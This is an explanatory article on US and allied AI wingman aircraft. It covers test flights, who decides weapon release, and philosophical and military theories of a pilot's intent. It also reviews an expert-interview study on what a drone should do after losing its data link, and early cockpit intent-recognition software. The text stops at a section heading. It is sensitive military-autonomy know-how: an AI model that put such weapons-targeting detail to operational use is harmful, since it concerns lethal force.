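# AI wingmen and the pilot's intent: how uncrewed aircraft could infer it, act on it and be trusted

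## What is an AI wingman, and who commands it?

An AI wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that flies itself and performs tasks under the direction of a human pilot, usually in a nearby fighter. The US Air Force calls such aircraft Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which is also the name of the programme that buys them. Some writers prefer "loyal wingman" or "synthetic wingman". Flying with one is a form of manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), in which a human in a crewed vehicle directs uncrewed vehicles on a shared mission.

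The Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* lists strike, reconnaissance and electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving enemy radars and radios) among these aircraft's missions. The Air Force wants them because they extend the reach of crewed fighters for less money and with less risk to aircrews.

### The human wingman, the drone and the missile

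Fighters rarely fly alone. The smallest ordinary formation is a pair made up of a flight leader and a wingman. The leader decides where the pair goes and what it attacks. The wingman holds a position from which each can protect the other, searches the part of the sky the leader isn't watching, calls out threats, and attacks the targets the leader assigns.

The pilots need to say very little to each other to do this, because they have learned the same tactics and briefed the mission together, and the wingman knows roughly what the leader is trying to do. A radio call can be a few code words long, and if the radio fails, the wingman still has the briefing and a decent idea of what the leader would want next. Much of a good wingman's value comes from acting on the leader's intent without needing orders. That intent is what the leader is committed to achieving, together with the reasons, priorities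 and plans that go with it.

The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, sits in a ground station and steers the aircraft over a satellite link. A fighter pilot alone in a cockpit can't steer a second aircraft while flying their own, so an AI wingman has to fly itself while the pilot gives it tasks.

Unlike a missile, an AI wingman can carry out one task after another while its fuel lasts, fire missiles it carries, and return to base. A missile flies only once, and the main human decision comes at or before launch. The distinction isn't exact, because missiles also fly themselves, and some can circle, accept a new target or break off an attack. But a wingman receives orders throughout its flight, in situations nobody anticipated at the briefing, and has to work out how to carry out each one.

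### The parts of the system

In such a team, the crewed fighter has a device in the cockpit for giving orders, and the uncrewed aircraft carries two separate layers of software. A radio data link joins the two aircraft, and a ground station can also take control.

The most important distinction here is between two layers of software. Bradley (2026), in *Beyond the Airframe*, calls them "platform autonomy", which keeps the jet stable, controlled and airworthy, and "mission autonomy", which makes the tactical decisions. Roughly, mission autonomy picks a heading and platform autonomy holds it. Bradley is a former F-16 pilot who now works for Shield AI, which makes the mission software Hivemind.

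The Air Force buys the two layers separately. It has written a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), so that one company's mission software can run on another company's aircraft. A flight in February 2026 showed that this works. ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026) carried a statement about the flight from the manufacturer, Anduril. According to the statement, a YFQ-44A prototype took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind came on and worked through a series of test cards (lists of planned in-flight tests). Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own mission software, Lattice, which completed the same test points before the aircraft landed.

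If an AI wingman ever interprets its pilot's intent, it will presumably do so in its mission software, or in cockpit software that feeds it. Two wingmen of the same type could then respond differently to the same order because they run different companies' software. The Air Force has not settled on a main supplier of mission software. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) names Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace as the competitors for that contract.

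The cockpit device has so far been a tablet. For a test in October 2025, engineers fitted an F-22, a single-seat fighter, with a "pilot vehicle interface", which Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* describes as essentially a tablet-like system tied into the jet's existing mission systems. The orders went out through data links and software-defined radios from L3Harris. Inside the F-22, a computing module named GRACE connected the tablet to the rest of the system, according to the companies' release in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. GRACE is meant to make it easier to load new software onto the F-22, including software for directing drones.

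The data link is the fragile part, since an enemy can jam it and distance or terrain can block it. A later section covers what a wingman should do after it loses the link.

In tests, someone on the ground often commands the aircraft. The other prototype, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours on its first flight with mission software from Collins, according to Military Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026). In combat the plan is for a fighter pilot to direct it, though not necessarily the same pilot throughout. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass control of these aircraft back and forth. A wingman might then start a mission with one person's briefing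 and finish it under the orders of someone who never heard that briefing. Human wingmen also sometimes change leaders in flight, but they can ask the new leader what he or she intends to do.

### Where the US programme stands

Two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury, are in production as of December 2026. The prototypes' designations have an extra Y, as in YFQ-44A. The programme has moved fast for military aircraft. The prototypes first flew in August and October 2025, according to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics' FQ-42 And Anduril's FQ-44 Into Production*. The production contracts followed in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

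The Air Force has also increased the number of aircraft it plans to buy. When it awarded the contracts, it intended to buy more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air Data News' *US Air Force moves CCA combat drones into production phase*. By December the goal was at least 500 by 2032, with the first entering service around the end of the decade. The Air Force's larger ambition has long been a fleet of at least 1,000. F-22 pilots are due to direct the aircraft first, followed later by pilots of the F-35 and the F-47, a fighter still in development.

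A squadron-sized Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is working out how to use the aircraft. In April it finished a first exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) presents this as a move towards experimenting earlier, with operators in the lead. In July the unit took CCAs to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada and flew them in the same airspace as crewed aircraft. Its commander, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, said in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) that the point was to operate "outside of a traditional test environment".

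### What the humans ordered and what the aircraft decided

Press accounts of the test flights use the word "controlled" for almost anything, from steering a drone to naming a goal and leaving the rest to software. These are very different achievements. ("Decided" is shorthand here for whatever the software worked out without a human specifying it.)

The first flight in which an F-22 pilot directed a drone took place over Nevada on 21 October 2025. The drone was an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that stands in for newer aircraft in tests. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) says the pilot used a tablet for "command and control", and Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22, says the pilot sent "control directions". According to Australian Aviation, the pilot took the MQ-20 through a specific mission profile. People made the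 choices described in these accounts. The test was mainly to see whether the tablet, radios and drone would work together, and they did.

A second F-22 and MQ-20 test, flown from Edwards in early 2026, involved more varied orders. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force pairs F-22 fighter with MQ-20 combat drone* mentions manoeuvres, waypoints, a combat air patrol and a sequence for engaging an airborne threat. An order to fly to a waypoint leaves software little to decide beyond the path. A combat air patrol, which means guarding an area against enemy aircraft, leaves more open, including the turns, the speed and where the sensors look, but the pilot still chose the task.

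Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that Hivemind's February flight on the YFQ-44A included "mid-mission updates and initial operational behaviors". The software flew test points that people had laid out beforehand, and it handled changes to the mission partway through. Shield AI contrasts this with an ordinary autopilot, which follows a preplanned route and can't reroute around a moving obstacle.

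Weapons tests followed. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes Gen. Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible because a human decides that the aircraft may fire, and software carries out the steps. But how much the software has to judge depends on how wide the parameters are, and the announcement doesn't specify them. To take two hypothetical examples, "this aircraft, now" is close to pulling a trigger, while "anything hostile in this area for the next ten minutes"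 would leave the software to judge what the pilot meant by hostile. A later section covers the rules on the use of force.

Over the summer, crewed fighters began to fly alongside both prototypes, but their pilots weren't controlling the drones, as D'Urso (2026) points out in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. A fighter pilot first did so in early October, when an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A. The Air Force said that the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback" and issued "high-level tactical directives", which the drone's autonomy software carried out through dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis (2026) gives the same account in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

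This flight came closest of all to the relationship between a leader and a wingman, because the pilot said what to do and the software worked out how to fly it. But the software was still carrying out tasks the pilot had stated, and there was only one wingman, while the plans call for several.

Flights of several aircraft at once followed within weeks. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported in November that Hivemind had flown CCAs in a multi-aircraft formation for the first time and had executed counter-air tactics beyond visual range, meaning against aircraft too far away to see. Comoglio (2026), citing Shield AI in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, dates the flight to 26 October. The flight is a real advance in coordination between machines. It is weaker evidence of how well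 software understands people, because keeping formation depends on where the other aircraft are and not on what a human wants. A "tactic" can also be either a stored pattern that a person selects or a plan that software composes on the spot, and the software decides much only in the second case.

The largest test so far is only beginning. On 3 December the Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left Creech for Exercise Emerald Flag, which is run from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and focuses on networks and command and control. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, report that flight trackers followed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s for roughly 1,785 miles to Tyndall, a base near Eglin. Reports so far cover only the journey and the plan, so outsiders cannot yet tell what humans order and what the aircraft decide during the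 exercise.

Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said in September that CCAs would for the first time join older and newer fighters in an offensive push against enemy air power. He expected small steps like this to build "intangibles like trust in the CCA". On the technical side, he wanted to know whether the radio works and whether the pilot can give a very explicit order by pressing a button, asking, "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?"

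### Other programmes

Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat is the most advanced allied counterpart to have flown with American forces. Boeing developed it first for the Royal Australian Air Force, and it is not formally part of the US Air Force's CCA programme. Tran's *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026* records that American airmen operated it during Exercise Valiant Shield, on the Pacific island of Rota, from 21 June to 1 July 2026. It flew there with an F-15EX, a two-seat fighter, and Janes reports that its schedule included defensive and offensive missions against aircraft. Unlike the F-22, the F-15EX has room for a second crew member, who can look after the drone while the pilot flies.

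The US Navy has tested Shield AI's software on a BQM-177A target drone during a mission beyond the sight of its remote operator. A programme lead told NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aircraft-buying command, that this lays the foundation for "autonomous mission planning in the future". The Marine Corps flew its XQ-58A Valkyrie drone with Air Force F-35s in 2024. *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* (Newdick, 2026) describes growing interest among European allies and an American effort to make a wide mix of future aircraft work together. If that effort succeeds, wingmen will take orders from pilots who trained in different air forces and may mean slightly different things by the same words.

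### Too many wingmen for one pilot

The number of wingmen one pilot will direct is unclear. Trevithick notes that past proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. The number matters because each wingman adds to the pilot's workload. If, for illustration, each one needed an order every minute, a pilot with three would have to give an order every 20 seconds, and a pilot with eight every 7.5 seconds. The pilot would also have to deal with everything the wingmen send back, fly the fighter and stay alive.

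On 1 December 2026 Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on military training and simulation that the service would "risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Cropsey said that the mental load on operators is already overwhelming, before any CCA has entered service. The general suggested the mobile phone as a model because it is a very complex machine with a simple interface. Cropsey believes the work isn't finished until the choice facing the person in the middle of the battle is "largely intuitive".

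A simpler screen would make each order easier to give, but the pilot would still have to give all of them. A wingman that understood the pilot's intent would need fewer orders. Suppose a pilot turns north to attack a group of enemy fighters. Without being told, a human wingman would move to cover the exposed side, keep enough fuel for the trip home, and leave the radar off if the approach was meant to be a surprise. A machine that only executes stated tasks would need three orders from a pilot who is busy with the attack.

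A wrong guess about the pilot's intent takes more attention than giving an order would. The pilot has to notice that the wingman is doing something odd, figure out why, and correct it, possibly mid-fight. So inference reduces the pilot's workload only if it is right often enough and its mistakes are minor and easy to spot. Less ambitious remedies include giving each pilot fewer wingmen, or agreeing before take-off on plans that the pilot can call up by name.

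### Does any AI wingman infer intent today?

No air force or manufacturer has publicly demonstrated an uncrewed combat aircraft, in service or in testing, that infers what its pilot wants. The aircraft they have demonstrated carry out tasks that somebody stated, and software decides a growing share of the details.

One company seems to say otherwise. Bradley, who works for the company that sells Hivemind, writes that the software "understands commander intent" and can adapt and act when the data link is lost. Commander's intent is a military term for a superior's statement of a mission's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates once the plan no longer fits. Bradley offers no test result for the claim and doesn't explain how the software does this.

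The claim might well be true in a modest sense. A person could enter a goal and some limits before take-off, and Hivemind could then replan towards that goal as threats appear. This would be useful, particularly if the link were lost, and it fits Shield AI's description of software that reroutes and responds to unexpected conditions. Such software adapts to changes in its surroundings, but it wouldn't detect a change in the pilot's aims or infer a priority the pilot forgot to mention, as a human wingman does all the time.

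Much of this work is secret, so the lack of a public demonstration of a capability is only weak evidence that the aircraft don't have it.

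## What does a pilot's intent consist of?

To judge whether software has inferred a pilot's intent, we need to know what that intent consists of. A wingman that has only the pilot's goal is missing most of what it needs, although AI researchers often treat "intent" as another word for "goal".

If the pilot's goal is to find and identify ships that may be hostile, the wingman could fly low over them with its radar on or watch from far away with a camera. When fuel runs short, it could continue or turn back. It could treat its own loss as acceptable or as a disaster. Each of these choices is compatible with the goal, but the pilot would strongly object to some of them.

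### A commitment that guides later decisions

The philosopher Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that an intention is a distinct state of mind, not a mixture of desires and beliefs. People can rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today, even if they know they can't do both. Intending to do both would be irrational, because intentions are parts of plans, and an impossible plan can't coordinate anything. Similarly, a fighter pilot may want to attack two enemy formations, stay hidden and get home early. The wingman should act on whichever of these the pilot has settled on.

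Adopting a plan places several demands on the planner, according to a review of Michael Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The planner needs a special reason to give the plan up. The plan usually starts out sketchy, and the planner has to fill in the details when the time comes. It also has to be compatible with the planner's other plans and beliefs about the world.

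These features of plans would help a wingman infer its pilot's intent. Plans persist, so what the pilot intended two minutes ago is good evidence of what they intend now. Plans start out sketchy, which leaves details for the wingman to fill in. They also have to fit together, so one known intention rules out many others. If the pilot means to meet a tanker aircraft in half an hour, for example, the wingman can discard any guess that would leave the pilot too far away to get there in time.

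The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists several good reasons, from the same theory, for people to commit themselves in advance. Commitment lets them carry out long projects, coordinate with others, and decide ahead of time what to do in moments when they won't be able to think, or will think badly. Air combat involves all of these, which is why pilots make so many of their decisions on the ground.

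One of Bratman's examples poses a problem for inferring intentions from actions. A player tries two video games at once, one with each hand, and aims at a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows it. Each shot is difficult, so trying both is sensible. The player intentionally hits one of the targets. But Bratman argues that the player can't have *intended* to hit it, because the player was trying just as hard to hit the other, and intending to hit both would be irrational.

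A pilot might point a radar at two groups of aircraft, planning to attack whichever comes closer. Software that assigned one intention to each action would infer that the pilot had a contradictory plan.

Philosophers have disputed this argument for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the complaint that it posits too many intention-like states. Some critics reply that people can sensibly intend both things while hoping for one, and others hold that the requirements of consistency are a myth. The wingman has to predict a person, which doesn't require settling the dispute. People are consistent most of the time, so consistency is a useful assumption as long as the software can drop it.

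The theory moved into computer science early. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlined an artificial agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formally defined when an agent can drop its goals. Both works were about an agent's own intentions, but a wingman would need a similar model of its pilot's. When the pilot turns for home, the mission may be over, or the pilot may have given up on it or be drawing enemy fighters away so that the wingman can finish it. To tell these cases apart, the wingman needs a model of what would make this pilot give up.

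### An aim with all its connotations

Armed forces developed a broader idea of intent because orders never cover everything. In *The Operational Art*, the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann (2006) define intent as "an aim or purpose with all of ...". They divide it into an explicit part, which the commander states, and an implicit part, which the commander leaves unsaid to save time and assumes everyone understands.

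The implicit part limits what subordinates do without telling them what to do. A flight leader who tells a wingman to cover the north side doesn't add "without crossing the border, shooting at an airliner or flying into me". Pigeau and McCann describe an infinite space of possible solutions to a military problem, which legal, professional and ethical principles reduce to a much smaller acceptable region. The commander's stated intent then points to a place inside that region. A commander who can't count on subordinates to know the boundaries must also explain what *not* to do, which takes very long because unacceptable solutions far outnumber acceptable ones.

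This is roughly the position of an engineer who programs a wingman. Human pilots learn the boundaries by growing up in a society and then over a career. A chapter in Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008) describes the pyramid that the two scientists use to illustrate this. Explicit orders form the small tip, with personal, then military, then cultural expectations below them. Each layer is broader and more influential than the one above. The chapter also points out that nobody has shown that the layers have these relative sizes, or even that they separate neatly, since military habits grow out of a culture. So the pyramid is a reasonable reminder that most intent goes unspoken, but it doesn't measure the layers.

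Pigeau and McCann argue that to act well on unspoken intent, subordinates need to share the commander's knowledge, reason about as well as the commander, and be similarly committed to the mission. They were writing about people, and machines meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Engineers can easily give a wingman some of the knowledge by loading maps, rules and the mission plan. Its reasoning may be better than a human's for plotting an intercept but worse for noticing that a fishing boat is behaving oddly.

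Commitment is the strangest case. The chapter mentions employees who "work to rule", following their instructions to the letter in order to slow everything down. A machine that can only follow its instructions literally could produce much the same result, though not out of resentment.

Complete agreement is out of reach even among humans. Pigeau and McCann say it would take a unit made up entirely of clones of the commander. Instead, commanders explain a lot at the start and less later. They cite interviews in which Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders to graph how much effort they had put into making their intent clear during a twelve-month operation. Most had worked hard at it for the first four to six months, and much less towards the end. Pigeau and McCann hypothesize that the commanders had grown confident that their subordinates understood the meaning behind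 their orders. A pilot who takes over a wingman from another controller in mid-flight won't have months to build that confidence.

Commander's intent, which the previous section introduced, is the formal attempt to write some of this down. It comes from the pilot's superiors, and the pilot's own intent has to fit within it. But the pilot's intent also includes many details that no superior would bother to state, such as which side to approach from.

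Stouffer and Farley's collection includes two practical examples from Colonel Bernd Horn. In August 1994 the Canadian commander of the UN mission in Rwanda heard reports of mass killings in the south-east, but had few troops to send. He sent one platoon of fewer than 40 soldiers, with orders to reassure people by their presence and to check whether the reports were true. The soldiers understood the purpose and worked out for themselves that they should hide how few they were. They patrolled constantly, on foot and in vehicles, until local officials believed that one or two companies had arrived. Nobody had ordered the bluff, and soldiers who knew only that they had to go there and patrol would have had no reason to try it.

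In the other, less flattering story, Horn was commanding a battalion after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave his officers detailed orders to remove any ambiguity. Months later he saw what one platoon commander had passed on to his own subordinates. Although Horn's intent had gone through only two officers to reach them, they received just three lines saying, in effect, that he had no idea what was happening, that they should be ready to move and that it could be to anywhere.

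Not everyone thinks the written statement is worth having. An article in the Canadian Army's journal, the Government of Canada's *Short Bursts*, argues that a separate paragraph of commander's intent has no precedent in Canadian or Allied doctrine before the 1990s, and that notable commanders of earlier wars and their subordinates never wrote one because they didn't need to. That may be right about people who had trained together for years. If so, they relied mostly on the unspoken part of intent, which is a problem for AI wingmen because that is the part a machine is least likely to have.

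### Six levels, from why to how

A definition of intent that includes "all of its associated connotations" may suit an officer, but it is too vague to program from, so engineers need intent broken into parts. A set of levels from *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) is useful here, although it was devised for a different purpose. The levels belong to the Joint Control Framework, which describes episodes in which people and automation share control. Lundberg and Johansson tried it on an air traffic control tower and on a design for managing drone traffic.

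The levels come from three older schemes. One describes a technical system from its purpose down to its parts, another describes control as constant correction, and the third describes what an operator is aware of. The schemes had similar levels, so they were merged, and the framing of the situation was given its own level at the top.

The levels come in pairs, which cover why, what and how. The table below applies them to a mission in which a fighter pilot and an AI wingman look for possibly hostile vessels sighted outside national waters. The country is neither quite at peace nor at war.

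| Question | Level | What it covers | In the reconnaissance mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | A search for possible intruders during a tense period, in which a wrong move could make things worse |
| Why | 5. Effects | The goals to achieve or maintain | Find, identify and report the vessels; avoid accidents; protect aircraft and information from an enemy |
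| What | 4. Values | Priorities, trade-offs and criteria | The wingman takes more risk than the crewed fighter; both obey the rules of engagement |
| What | 3. Generic plans | Plans and procedures that exist before anyone carries them out | The wingman follows a search pattern while the pilot patrols nearby; both have a plan for emergencies |
| How | 2. Implementation | Fitting the plan to the moment | Start the next leg early because of cloud; point the camera at a new contact; send the picture |
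| How | 1. Physical objects | The things involved and their properties | Two aircraft, their sensors and fuel, the data link, the vessels, the weather |

Each level gives the reason for the one below it. The wingman points its camera at a vessel because the search plan includes identifying contacts. It follows that plan because someone judged it a good trade-off between speed and risk. The trade-off was worth making because the mission is to find out who is out there, and that is the mission because of what the government believes is going on.

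A machine mostly observes the bottom of the table, which makes the pilot's reasons hard to infer. Suppose the pilot slows down. This could be a matter of implementation, because the pilot is early for the next leg. It could reflect values, if the pilot has decided to let the wingman get close first. Or the pilot may have seen something that changed the frame, and no longer thinks of this as a search. The throttle moves the same way in each case, but the wingman should respond quite differently. The next section covers methods for inferring reasons from actions.

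A pilot can also give instructions at any level, if the software allows it. According to Lundberg and Johansson, people might tell a system what is going on (for example, that this is an emergency transport), set its goals, change its priorities, choose which types of plan it uses, adjust how it carries them out, or alter the resources available to it.

An instruction's level depends on what it controls, whatever device the pilot uses to give it. A lever that sets a vehicle's speed works at level 1, while an identical lever that sets the balance between two goals works at level 4. On the tablet in an F-22, a button that means "target" conveys an object and an action to perform on it. A button beside it could mean "from now on, staying hidden matters more than speed", which would change the priorities behind everything the wingman did next.

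### Seven experts and a lost link

A 2023 study applied these levels to the intent of a fighter pilot with an AI wingman. The researchers used work domain analysis, which normally maps a technical system from its purposes down to its physical parts and links each part to the purposes it serves. They instead mapped the pilot's "intent space", meaning all the choices the pilot might consider and commit to, and replaced the method's usual five levels with the six of the Joint Control Framework.

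The researchers searched the literature for earlier analyses of uncrewed aircraft and kept eight of the 14 suitable documents they found. They then held one-hour interviews with seven Swedish experts: four experienced fighter pilots, a ground control station operator and two specialists in uncrewed aircraft operations. Each interview worked a bit like a tabletop role-playing game. The expert played the fighter pilot, the interviewer moved the story along, and they drew and pushed objects around on large sheets of paper.

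The story was the reconnaissance mission in the table, set around 2040. The researchers built two events into it. The expected event was a handover, in which a ground operator gave the pilot control of the wingman at a rendezvous point. The unexpected event was a data link failure while the wingman was searching, which left the two aircraft unable to communicate.

The interviews added much that was missing from the documents, which contained little about standard procedures and nothing about contingency plans, although pilots relied on both. The experts also distinguished *safety*, which concerns accidents, from *security*, which concerns people who mean harm. They treated safety, security and achieving the mission as the core goals, and two of the pilots said that commander's intent should determine the balance between them. One of these pilots explained that safety would come before security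 and the mission in a peacetime reconnaissance flight.

The experts didn't want to control the wingman, because they already had enough to do. But if they couldn't understand and predict what it was doing, they wouldn't trust it and might well take control of it anyway.

The handover produced a single pattern of intent. The experts generally saw it as a moment when an accident was possible and close coordination was essential. The pilot would use the flight plan to find the wingman, confirm with the ground operator that it was the right aircraft, and check its fuel and any faults. During the transfer the pilot would watch the strength of the link and want to be able to cancel or refuse, and afterwards would confirm that the transfer had worked. Where pilots expect an event and have a standard procedure for it, a wingman could infer much of their intent by having the procedure and detecting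 which step the pilot has reached.

The experts treated the loss of the link differently. The default was to try to restore it, but they split into three groups over what should happen if that failed.

Three of the fighter pilots and the ground operator would continue the mission as long as the wingman seemed fine and kept to its search plan. One of them noted that links drop out because of weather, distance or obstacles, so a dropout was an acceptable risk and no reason to change anything. The three pilots would track the wingman, probably by radar, to compare its position with where it should be. An odd flight path would mean that something had gone wrong.

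The two specialists in uncrewed aircraft would abort. They saw an aircraft out of contact as a danger to the people and buildings below it. One of them said the wingman should make a controlled landing at a designated airfield, or a controlled crash in a zone set aside for it.

The remaining fighter pilot would also abort, but was worried about the information on board and considered destroying the wingman a viable option. That would take the same steps as attacking an enemy: find the aircraft, fix its position, track it, target it, engage it and assess the result.

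The experts had heard the same account of what physically happened, but they disagreed about what kind of event it was, which is the question at the top of the table. Those who would carry on saw a routine nuisance, so the mission stayed the most important goal, the existing search plan still applied, and the pilot's task was to keep watch. The specialists saw a hazard to the public, so they put safety first and called for the emergency plan. The pilot who feared a leak saw a security problem, so protecting the secrets mattered more than saving the aircraft, and the suitable procedure was the one for attacking a target. In each case, the later steps are reasonable if one accepts the first judgement.

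With no radio, the wingman would have to guess whether the pilot meant to carry on or to shoot it down, and watching the pilot might not help much at first. A pilot who meant to carry on would point a radar at the wingman to check that it was keeping to its plan, but one who meant to shoot it down would probably start by doing the same.

The majority's answers also suggest that a pilot could mistake a wingman's good decision for a fault. If the wingman spotted a missile site and sensibly flew around it, a pilot who was watching for deviations might conclude that it had malfunctioned. A later section discusses what a wingman should do in this situation.

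### How much weight the interviews can bear

Seven people is a very small sample, as the researchers acknowledge. One of the three responses to the link loss came from a single pilot. The two specialists in uncrewed aircraft agreed with each other, but that could be chance rather than an effect of their profession. The study is good evidence that experts can frame a lost link in incompatible ways, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would.

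The disagreement might also be easier to fix than it looks. The researchers suggest that the experts answered differently partly because they made different assumptions about the context, including which core goals came first. In a real mission, the briefing could state the priority, such as "if we lose the link, protecting the data matters more than the aircraft". All seven experts might then have given the same answer. The study didn't test that, but it would be easy to test.

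People's accounts of their own behaviour are also unreliable. The experts described what they would do while sitting at a table with a sheet of paper, and the researchers acknowledge that interviews capture only a stated theory of intent, which needs checking against what people actually do. An expert can easily talk about shooting down their own wingman in an interview, but a pilot in a cockpit, in a period of tension short of war, might hesitate or be too busy to interpret the event at all.

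The researchers chose the six levels before sorting what they read and heard into them, so the result is no evidence that these are the right levels or that pilots' minds work this way. The scheme has to be justified by its usefulness. It is fairly useful, because it showed where the experts disagreed. A list of goals alone would have shown only that they all cared about the mission, safety and security.

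The models are also static. They show the choices a pilot could make and how these connect, but not how the pilot changes course as new information arrives. This is a serious gap for an AI wingman, because an out-of-date reading of the pilot's intent does the most damage when that intent changes. The study produced requirements for a future system but no software, so nobody has tested whether a machine could use these models to understand a pilot.

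### From interviews to logged actions

A newer project from Lund University in Sweden starts to fill two of these gaps by recording actions instead of opinions and placing them in time. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a search and rescue simulator in which an operator works with one drone and one ground robot. The software logs the operator's actions, including camera choice, sensor use, route and speed changes, along with data from both vehicles. The researchers then sort an episode into moments of perception, decision and action, and assign these moments to the same six levels. The original framework already included a notation for this kind of timeline.

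In their example, an operator is driving the ground robot and watching its video when a survivor comes into view. The operator marks the survivor's position on the map. The researchers count this as a decision at the level of frames and effects, because the job has changed from searching to rescuing. The operator approaches slowly, with heat sensors on in case there are more casualties, then speeds up because the path looks clear. When debris appears, the operator backs away with the joystick. The drone could help, but the operator decides to do without it to save time, commits to another route, and studies the debris on camera. It looks dangerous, so the operator puts stability ahead of speed and steers around it.

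Within a few minutes the operator's priority changes from care to speed and back to care, while the goal of reaching the survivor stays the same. The static model leaves out these changes in priority. A helper that tracked only the goal would miss both of them and might hurry the operator at the wrong moment.

Assigning the labels in this example also takes a lot of interpretation. A log can record that the operator retreated and didn't call the drone, but not that the reason was to save time. The operator might have forgotten about the drone or distrusted it. Maben and colleagues present this one episode as a demonstration and report no test of whether the labels match what operators had in mind. Driving a robot around rubble is also much slower than air combat, and nobody in the scenario is trying to deceive the operator.

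The paper's introduction lists real-time inference of intent among the platform's capabilities, but its conclusion describes it as work in progress. The team is developing a Bayesian method that would assign a probability to each intention the operator might have and update the probabilities with every new action. So far, the platform records the actions such a method could learn from.

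## How can a machine work out what the pilot is trying to do?

Sensors in a cockpit can record that a pilot looked at the map, pressed a button and turned left. To infer the pilot's intent from these events, software needs a model of why pilots do such things. The first models, in the 1980s, were large hand-built diagrams that linked actions to reasons. Later researchers split the problem into *activity recognition*, working out which task the pilot is doing now (such as studying a video picture), and *goal recognition*, working out what the pilot is trying to achieve (such as identifying a ship).

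Engineers wrote most of this software to help the crew of the aircraft it runs on. An AI wingman would need to make much the same inferences about a pilot in another aircraft, usually with less information, because it receives data on the pilot's gaze and button presses only if the fighter sends them over the data link.

### Associate systems

An associate system is cockpit software that infers what the crew is doing and offers help, as a human crew member would. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began funding one for fighter pilots in the 1980s, called the Pilot's Associate. The US Army followed in the 1990s with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for attack helicopter crews.

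Researchers wanted computers to infer intent because people were too busy to explain themselves. In *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, McCoy, who worked for the fighter manufacturer McDonnell Aircraft, proposed this for crewed space platforms, where a few people would have to control many automated subsystems. The paper also mentions an earlier proposal to do the same for fighter pilots, who have little time and a high workload.

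Both associates used a graph of plans and goals. Broad goals, such as surviving the mission, sit at the top. Each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan into the smaller goals it requires, down to single actions such as releasing a decoy. When the pilot acts, the software starts at that action and searches upwards. If it reaches a plan that the pilot is already following, it treats the action as a step in that plan. If it reaches only a different plan, the pilot may have switched to that plan. If it reaches no plan, the pilot may have made a mistake.

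For example, a hard turn might be linked to both "evade a missile" and "line up for an attack". If a missile warning has just sounded, the software can choose evasion and show the pilot the displays that help with it. A path through the graph leads from how the pilot is acting to why, much like the levels of intent in the previous section, so it gives a reason for the action as well as a label.

The drawback is that experts have to draw every link by hand, so a sensible action that nobody thought of looks the same as a mistake. When several paths fit, the graph alone doesn't show which goal is more likely. Cooper, Horvitz and Curry, in *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems*, reviewed logical and probabilistic ways to infer a pilot's leading goal from the state of the flight, the aircraft's configuration and the pilot's activity. Most later methods for pilots score possible goals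 numerically. Christopher Miller, who worked on the helicopter associate, came to favour having pilots state their intent, which a later section discusses.

### Recognising the current task

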